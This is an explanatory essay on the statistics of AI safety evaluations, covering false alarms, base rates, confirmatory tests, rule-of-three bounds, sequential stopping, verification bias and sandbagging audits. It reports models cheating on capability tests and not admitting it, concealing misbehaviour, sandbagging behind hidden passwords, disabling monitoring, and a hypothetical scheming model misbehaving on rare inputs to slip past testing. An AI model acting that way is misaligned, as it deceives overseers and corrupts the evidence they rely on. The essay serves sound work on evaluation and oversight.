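| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting the cheating as success credits the model with skills it did not show. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to do the work honestly. Excluding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. *How to game the METR plot* similarly points out that a model's time horizon can rise a good deal if the model succeeds on a few of the longest tasks through luck or overfitting.

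METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Because the test provided so little information, METR in effect went back to the base rate, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

Other models cheat too. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses the cybersecurity ones in detail. In these tasks, a model must hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Another language model read the record of every run and looked for actions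 that broke the rules or went outside the task.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it.

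An attempt to cheat does not necessarily inflate a published score. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the published results. This review takes time, and a developer that relies on automatic scoring may not do it.

Models also cheat at different rates, which makes their scores harder to compare. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. If two models are equally capable, the one that cheats more will tend to score higher when no one checks for cheating. A specificity measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

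The test answers may also have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the answer to a question about virus recovery may get the question right without being able to solve a similar new problem. Developers can't easily rule this out if the questions, or discussions of them, have been on the internet for years.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that automatic marking creates a broader bias by favouring clear-cut tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker performance on messy real work. This is a good reason to doubt that a long time horizon on a benchmark carries over to an ordinary research job. It is less reassuring about computer hacking, where some dangerous tasks are themselves clear-cut.

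In tests of propensity, testers may mistake obedience or role-play for intent. If they tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then give it a chance to disable its monitoring, it may do so because it thinks they asked it to. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne discusses AISI's criticism of such tests and agrees that when a model may only be following instructions, its behaviour does not show that it is likely to scheme in real use. Some researchers defend frightening demonstrations because they attract money and talent to AI safety. Mayne replies that bad evaluations direct those resources to the wrong problems.

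### What makes a dangerous system look harmless

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. It gives an example of how much weak elicitation can understate those abilities. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

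Computing time has a similar effect. Testers normally stop a model after a fixed number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported on runs with 10 to 50 times the usual token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An average run at the highest limit cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

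*More compute, more capability*, a later work from AISI, shows how much the token limit can change an assessment. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, this rose to about 14 hours. A low limit reduces success most on long tasks because they need the most tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so a low limit can distort the base rate for the next model as well as the current model's score.

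More computing time does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind this work, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task under each set of conditions. Giving models much more computing time than usual added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The gain varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On a set of software tasks and a set of medical conversations, the gain was about 0.3 points.

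A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Testers can check whether more tokens would help by plotting success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score underestimates what the model can do. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling-off.

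Even with good elicitation, a few failures are only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a statistical test of whether a model's true success rate is below a chosen limit. If a model fails every time, testers need 299 independent attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. With 20 attempts, they can conclude only that its success rate is below about 14%. Both conclusions apply only to the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used.

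Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, have a mathematical model of how such misses add up. Their tests look for different levels of danger, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is *Y* and *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than *y* is

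F(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *Y*.

Suppose that the sensitivity is 2 at every level. The tests then miss a system one unit beyond a danger threshold with probability e⁻², or about 14%, and the estimate is on average about half a unit too low. If the tests are less sensitive at higher levels, the estimate falls further below the true level as systems improve. The model can only underestimate danger because it assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, an assumption that cheating breaks.

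Testers sometimes look for simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. In *our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research checked how well such tests had predicted its later results on scheming. Their predictive power ranged from low to medium. The easy versions helped somewhat, while the hard versions were useless or even misleading. Apollo used only a small set of tests, but it considers this reliability clearly too low for the high-stakes decisions that safety frameworks govern.

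All these errors can happen even when a model is doing its best. A model with evaluation awareness may also behave well only because it has noticed the test. The researchers who found the empty-file mistake also measured how often models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Models mentioned this in 60% to 87% of runs when a memo told them that someone was logging and reviewing their actions, and in 0% to 40% with a more ordinary memo, though the second range comes from only ten runs per model. The models behaved about the same whether they believed they were being tested or in real use, whereas Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 found a modest difference. Neither result shows what a more capable model would do, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

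Sandbagging would be worse because it affects the models that testers most want to catch. If half of all dangerous models deliberately failed the test in the table above, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 45%. At a base rate of 20%, a model that tested negative would then have a 13% chance of being dangerous, instead of 2.6%. Barnett and Thiergart think further training might help where people can supply examples of the right answers. They do not think it would work for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody has the examples.

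A scheming model might pass even if it can't tell a test from real use. Redwood Research points out that it could misbehave on a tiny, arbitrary share of its inputs. If it misbehaves on one input in a million, testers who try 10,000 inputs have about a 1% chance of catching it. If the public then sends 10 million inputs, it will misbehave about ten times.

GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which it tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these faults, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model could produce one just as easily.

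### What happens when many tests run at once

Developers usually run many tests on each model. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The model will set off 10 false alarms on average, and almost certainly at least one if the tests are independent. Now suppose the model is dangerous in just one of the 200 ways tested, and the relevant test has a 90% chance of detecting it. The developer can expect 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so each alarm has only about an 8% chance of being true.

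The number of alarms is also somewhat informative. If the tests were independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 16 alarms, so 25 would suggest a real problem. But AI tests often share a grader or a software environment, so one fault can set off many alarms at once, as the empty file did.

The standard statistical remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, the developer would have to lower each test's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.025%. But the stricter tests would miss many more dangerous systems. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width for safe and dangerous systems, a test that used to catch 90% of the dangerous ones would now catch only about 29%, which is too low for a first screen.

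The most alarming score also tends to be exaggerated. Suppose a model takes 200 tests of 64 questions, and its true success rate on every test is 20%. Its best result will probably be around 35% through luck alone. If the developer repeats that test with new questions of the same kind, the score will tend to fall back towards 20%, although the model has not changed. A developer that reports only its most striking result therefore makes the model seem more alarming than it is, unless it also says how many tests it ran.

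Automated red-teaming is an extreme form of this selection, because a program may try huge numbers of inputs and keep the worst response. Redwood Research expects that a hard enough search will make almost any current model behave badly, whether or not it is scheming. To interpret the result, testers would need to know how badly a harmless model of the same kind behaves under the same search, and they don't know this.

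Repeating a test is an easy way to reduce the effect of luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck in each of five runs, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice. The rule does not protect against a faulty grader, which can make the same mistake in every run.

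## What must a second test do to confirm the first?

In the example of 10,000 AI systems, 180 dangerous systems and 490 safe ones tested positive, so a system that tested positive had a 27% probability of being dangerous. Suppose the testers give all 670 a second test with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the first. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 162 of the dangerous systems and about 25 of the safe ones. A system that tests positive both times then has an 87% probability of being dangerous.

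But the safe systems that reach the second test are the ones the first test wrongly flagged, and whatever caused those errors may cause the second test to make them too. Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of these systems, or 245. It still catches 162 dangerous systems, so 162 of the 407 systems it flags are dangerous, and the probability of danger is 40%. The Bayes factor of the second positive has fallen from 18 to 1.8.

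The problem would not show up in the second test's accuracy figures. If the second test also wrongly flags 245 of the 9,310 safe systems that the first test cleared, its overall specificity is still 95%. A second test confirms the first only to the extent that their errors are independent, and testers can check this only by running both tests on the same systems and comparing the results with known answers.

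### Why two AI tests can make the same mistake

The most obvious shared cause is the grader. Many tests use a language model to judge another model's answers, and testers often add more judges to be safe. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the extra judges add. They made ten judges out of five openly available models, each with two styles of prompt, and asked them which of two answers was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent judges is

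*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which here comes to about 3.5. This figure describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found higher correlations among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from one company and judges from several, so choosing a judge from a rival company may not help much.

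When Hossain and colleagues added five of the weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three strong judges alone (93.3%), which suggests that independent judges add little if they are often wrong.

Even a different type of grader may repeat the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built specifically for grading, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised graders. People also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones, so a small set of hand-marked transcripts is useful for checking automated graders.

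Tests can also share tasks or software. The empty file that made OpenAI's o1 appear to be scheming would have produced the same false alarms in any later test that used the same scenario and scoring program. Leaked answers cause a similar problem, since a model that has memorised the answers to one set of questions will do well on every test that uses those questions.

A second negative also adds almost nothing if the model recognises both tests and behaves well in both for that reason. In the previous section's example, the base rate is 20% and half of all dangerous models deliberately fail the test. After one negative, the probability of danger is 12.6%. A second negative lowers it only to 12.3% if the same models also recognise the second test, but to 1.5% if they don't.

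*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point using information theory. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, testers observe only behavior that the strategy produces. This limits how much the tests can reveal together, however many there are. A useful second test would have to get around the strategy, for instance by being much harder to tell from real use.

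### Designing the confirmatory test

Before running the second test, testers should write down the hypothesis, the result that will decide it, and which results will count as inconclusive. "The model may be dangerous in biology" is too vague for a test to disprove, so the hypothesis should be more specific, such as "With its refusals removed, the model answers at least 80% of a new set of virology questions correctly."

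Small details belong in the plan because they can change the result. For example, OpenAI counted refusals in two ways, which put GPT-Rosalind-6 on opposite sides of the threshold. Anyone who chose between them after seeing both scores would in effect be choosing the conclusion. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a usual rule for handling cheating, and it published the figure that rule gave along with the alternatives.

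Hossain and colleagues registered one of their hypotheses in advance. They expected judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, to share more errors. Neither prediction held on one dataset, but on another the difference between families met the registered threshold. Without the registration, they could have dropped the first dataset and presented the second as the real test, and readers could not have known.

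The second test then needs fresh tasks. A model may have done well on the original ones through luck or because it had seen the answers, and the tasks that raised the suspicion can't serve as independent evidence for it. Reassuring results need fresh tasks too. Kaur cites research in which safe behaviour failed to carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure, so a model may pass because of a test's exact wording.

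It is best to change one condition at a time. Another automated grader, or a person, can regrade the existing transcripts before anyone runs the model again, which is inexpensive and exposes no one to new risk. Next, the testers can repeat the original tasks to check whether the first result was due to chance, then switch to new tasks, then change the tools or prompts. If the worrying result disappears at one of these steps, they know which condition to investigate. If they change everything at once and it disappears, they can't tell whether the first result was a false alarm or the new set-up was too weak to bring out the behaviour.

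Changing one condition at a time conflicts with the need for independence, which favours changing everything. A sensible compromise is to change one at a time until the cause is clear, then run a final test that shares as little as possible with the screening test.

Testers always need to know exactly which system they are testing, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes attaching a record of the system's exact configuration and an expiry date to each piece of evidence. When a developer changes one component, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. Srivastava, an independent researcher, acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the method improves decisions.

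Finally, another team should repeat the test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluators can check companies' claims without the same conflicts of interest. They may also avoid the first team's programming mistakes, but only if they write their own tasks and scoring code instead of reusing the developer's.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs. The probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. To find the limit, they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

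*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces the underlying calculation to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). After 30 clean runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

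A single bad run raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need roughly 475 runs to rule out a rate above 1%. They should decide beforehand whether to extend the test if that happens.

The rule assumes independent runs, but runs in AI tests often aren't independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in developers' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can simply be used as *n*. Three hundred clean runs of one task may show that the model rarely misbehaves on that task, but they provide little evidence about its behavior on other tasks.

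The formula for counting judges roughly estimates the loss. Suppose testers run 30 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is closer to 5.5% than to 1%. Running more tasks with fewer repeats would be a better use of the same budget.

A clean record also depends on how well the test detects bad runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If a grader misses half of the bad runs, 300 apparently clean runs rule out only a true rate of bad runs above about 2%.

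Counting clean runs is impractical for very rare behaviour, because ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million of them. Kaur suggests a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it gets none from a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A tester using fixed prompts to tell whether a model gives harmful answers 0.1% or 0.05% of the time would need about 4,400 harmless answers for equally strong evidence. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure at the original rates. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

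### When to stop

Testers can leave the number of runs open if they set a rule in advance for when to stop. In *sequential testing*, they check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is strong or precise enough. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. In his version, after each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

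Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model misbehaves in 5% of runs or 1%, and will accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. The usual limits are then 19 and 1/19. A bad run multiplies the ratio by 5 (5% divided by 1%), and a clean run multiplies it by 0.96 (95% divided by 99%). The tester could conclude that the rate is 5% after two bad runs among the first eight, or that it is 1% after 72 clean runs in a row.

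Unplanned stopping can make a model look better than it is, because the tester can stop when the score is favorable. Suppose a model guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions. After 99 questions, it has a 50% chance of having more right answers than wrong ones. But if the tester checks after every question and stops as soon as the right answers are ahead, the chance of reporting a score above half within those 99 questions is 92%.

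The same mistake can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without misbehaving. If a developer makes a trivial change and starts again after each fault, for up to five attempts in all, the chance of at least one clean set rises to 22%. If the developer reports only the clean set, its claim of 95% confidence would be unjustified.

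AISI has released a free tool called optstop that determines when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. As results come in, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that should contain the model's true score with a chosen probability (97% by default). It stops when this interval is narrower than a width the tester has set, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when the interval is no longer shrinking, because more runs would add little.

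Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs, and it saved between 57% and 97% of them. The scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Shorter evaluations would have fewer runs to save. The tasks also need to come in random order, because a set that starts with the easy ones would give a misleading early score.

Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what a safety test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it collects more data. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first trying the tool in "shadow mode", in which the full evaluation runs and optstop only records when it would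 have stopped.

Pilditch relies on a principle of Bayesian statistics that conclusions depend on the data and the prior assumptions, regardless of why testing stopped. This gives some protection in the guessing example, since a Bayesian with sensible assumptions would not draw a strong conclusion from one right answer out of one. But it requires a good statistical model and all of the data. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

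A confirmatory test needs to establish which side of the danger line a model's score falls on, more than it needs a precise estimate of the score. Pilditch notes that stopping at a chosen precision suits measuring how well a model performs, while a rule like Wald's suits choosing between hypotheses stated beforehand. A rough estimate is enough if the score is far above the line, but if the score is very close to it, even a five-point interval may be too wide to tell.

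Testers can also use Wald's method to decide when to involve human reviewers. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that chooses, for each item, whether to use an AI judge, a human reviewer, or one followed by the other. The tester sets the acceptable error rates and the number of items beforehand, along with a fallback test in case the items run out before the evidence is decisive. In the paper's numerical experiments, the procedure cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The savings depend on knowing how the AI judge errs, which usually requires people to mark a sample of the same items first.

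### Why some negative results need a second test

If only positive results get a confirmatory test, nobody finds out how many dangerous systems the screening test missed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

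| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If the rest were similar, about 50 of the 400 had cancer. The same reasoning gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. By these estimates, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The specificity rises from an apparent 58% to 91%.

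Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients for biopsy because they looked ill, the patients with normal scans who had biopsies would not represent those who did not. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26%.

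The correction needs enough negatives. Cronin and Vickers show that if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. A single patient out of 500 therefore changes the estimate by ten percentage points. This problem is worst for the best screening tests, because they produce few false negatives.

AI developers face the same bias whenever they run their deeper tests only on models with alarming scores. The EU Code's requirement for a full assessment whatever the first result would help, since models that pass the first test would be followed up too. But there are only a few dozen frontier models, so a developer will learn more about its tests' errors from individual conversations or runs, of which it has thousands.

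Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team wanted to know how often a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm without receiving crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A language model screened each conversation four times. Ash had its own safety classifier, which could display a crisis banner, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

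In the first 10,000 conversations, from September 2025, one flag out of four was enough for a review. Clinicians read 276 conversations, found real signs of risk in 45, and identified three in which the user had received no crisis resources. They could not sustain that much reading, so the team required three flags out of four for the 10,000 conversations from December. Clinicians then read 68 conversations and found real signs of risk in 35, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all 35.

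Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the language model flagged. But clinicians did not review the 456 of those conversations that the classifier had already caught. The three failures are 3.75% of the 80 real cases that clinicians confirmed, ten times the reported rate. Neither percentage covers conversations that the language model did not flag.

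To cover those, clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing the automated systems' results. Six showed real signs of risk. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. The model had also flagged five harmless conversations, so only 6 of its 11 positives were correct, even though its specificity was 99%. That is about what Bayes' rule gives for a base rate of 1%.

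With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for the failure rate. Only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean failing about half of the users who needed help. The 95% confidence interval for the language model's sensitivity is also wide, from 54% to 100%. To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of real cases, clinicians would need about 300 real cases. At a base rate of 1%, they would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find them.

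Random sampling is therefore an inefficient way to look for rare misses. Testers can reduce the number of follow-up tests needed by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are likely to be more common, and more lightly elsewhere. They can still apply the Begg and Greenes correction if they sample at random within each range of scores and record the proportion sampled from each. But they shouldn't leave out the lowest scores, because a model that deliberately hides a behaviour may score far below the cut-off.

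### When the two tests disagree

A positive first test can still be cause for concern after a negative second one. If the tests in the opening example are independent, a positive followed by a negative leaves a 3.7% probability of danger, almost twice the base rate of 2%. This figure depends heavily on the second test's sensitivity. It would be 0.4% with a sensitivity of 99%, but 16% with a sensitivity of 50%. Before trusting the negative, testers should check whether the second test would have found the danger if it were there, for example by running it on a model known to have the capability.

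In tests of capabilities, one genuine success counts for more than later failures, because it shows the model can do the task at least sometimes. Averaging the two tests' scores would hide this. Testers should read the transcript of the success, check for cheating or leaked answers, and try to reproduce it. If the success passes these checks, a failure on the second test suggests that its set-up was weaker or its tasks were harder.

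When two tests of a propensity disagree, both results may be correct. A model might disable its monitoring when the instructions stress its goal above everything else, and leave it alone otherwise. Changing one condition at a time can show which conditions lead to the behaviour, and the useful result is then how often it occurs under each set of conditions. How much the behaviour matters depends on how often those conditions occur in real use.

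If two tests disagree, running a third and going with the majority works only if the third test's errors are independent of the other two. A third test that uses the same grader as the first may repeat its mistake and make the majority wrong. The disagreement at least shows that something is wrong with one of the tests or that they measure different things. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that when every judge on a panel of AI judges makes the same error, it is harder to find because it produces no disagreement.

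If the results still disagree after all this, testers should report both and call the question unresolved. Srivastava's rules never allow a developer to treat an unresolved result as safe. This is reasonable when the possible harm is severe, though an unresolved result doesn't mean that the danger is real.

A positive second test after a negative first one suggests that other cleared systems may also be dangerous. Suppose the testers in the opening example check 300 of the 9,330 systems that the screening test cleared, chosen at random, and find one that is dangerous. They would then estimate that about 31 of all the cleared systems are dangerous and that the screening test has a sensitivity of 85%. If they find two, the estimated sensitivity drops to 74%, and they have good reason to test many more of the cleared systems.

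## Which deeper tests are used, and what have they found?

A good way to check whether a deeper test works is to try it on models with known faults. AISI did this for sandbagging in December 2025, with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged on at least one kind of task, such as science questions or simulated hacking. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

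The red team built both sandbaggers from the same strong model, Llama 3.3 70B. It trained them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. It also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours studying the models without training them and classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging on many tasks, was fit for release. In the second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had judged all five harmless.

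The game is useful for comparing detection methods because Taylor and colleagues tried ten of them on models whose faults they could verify. However, they tried some of the methods only after the game, when they knew the answers. The game also involved only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to provide reliable error rates. The table lists the main kinds of deeper test, roughly from least to most intrusive.

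| Method | Question it answers | What it changes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts | How did the model get this result? | Nothing | Reading time |
| Stronger elicitation | How much more can the model do with better prompts, better tools or more attempts? | The set-up around the model | Computing time |
| Red-teaming and automated audits | Can someone, or some situation, make the model behave badly? | The situations the model faces | Experts' time, or computing time plus human review |
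| Uplift trials | How much more can people do with the model than without it? | What the volunteers can do | Months of work, volunteers and sometimes a laboratory |
| Further training | What could the model do if someone retrained it? | The model's weights | Specialists, data and sometimes millions of dollars of computing |
| Examining internal activity | What does the model register without putting it into words? | Nothing if testers only measure; the model's processing if they intervene | Access to the weights, and specialists |

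### Reading transcripts

Studying many transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test, is usually called *log analysis*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) draws on a close reading of hundreds of transcripts. Some agents had found a benchmark's answers online, and others had reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the analysis. Scoring programs had also counted refusals as failures, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

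Transcripts can also expose testers' mistakes. While building a public ranking of AI agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a standard agent supplied with the benchmark TAU-bench. After the evaluation was finished, the transcripts showed that the agent's instructions contained real examples from the benchmark.

Rerunning a problem with a shortcut blocked can show whether the model needed it, which a transcript of the original run does not. Anthropic did this when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A better detection program flagged 11 more problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Where a rerun is affordable, it avoids METR's awkward choice of whether to count a cheating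 run as a success or a failure.

Because agents produce far more text than people can read, testers often use a program to label the transcripts and people to check a sample of the labels. The percentage of labels on which the two agree can be misleading. Researchers therefore often use *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

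One program in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) looked for cases in which an agent had verified its own work. Human reviewers found no verification in 75 of 81 transcripts, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been zero. The real program's kappa was 0.29, which is only fair agreement. The reviewers could see the program's answers while they worked, which may have biased their labels towards those answers.

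In the auditing game, automated readers raised many false alarms. One reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" by a harmless model called Baobab, partly because Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The blue team also distrusted Yew, another harmless model, because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted baseline, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for an attempt to hide its ability.

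Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its training had taught it to make the mistakes a weaker model would really make, and it did not need to reason about sandbagging in writing. In a practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts did catch a sandbagger whose mistakes were obviously deliberate. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without special training, but they do not guarantee it. Reading transcripts is still the sensible first step, because it takes little effort and catches programming mistakes that would spoil every later test.

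### Stronger elicitation

If the transcripts look sound, testers can try to improve the model's performance without altering it. The gains vary enormously. AISI's larger token budgets greatly improved performance on long cybersecurity tasks, but OpenAI had much less success with its model gpt-oss in 2025. This is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its weights and run or alter it. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find the most an attacker could get from it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

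In biology, the researchers had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which didn't improve its scores. On hacking exercises, they let it propose several next steps and choose the best, which helped only slightly. They also estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them.

Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the attacker. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computers can keep trying after hundreds of failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't. A test that counts any success in hundreds of attempts would therefore overstate the danger from the network attacker, and a test that allows one attempt would understate the danger from the attacker searching code.

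Testers may also try to detect sandbagging through elicitation, on the theory that changing the prompt should improve a model that is holding back more than an honest one. The blue team relied heavily on this theory in the first phase of the auditing game. It gave the models worked examples and sixteen general instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should have made no difference to an honest model.

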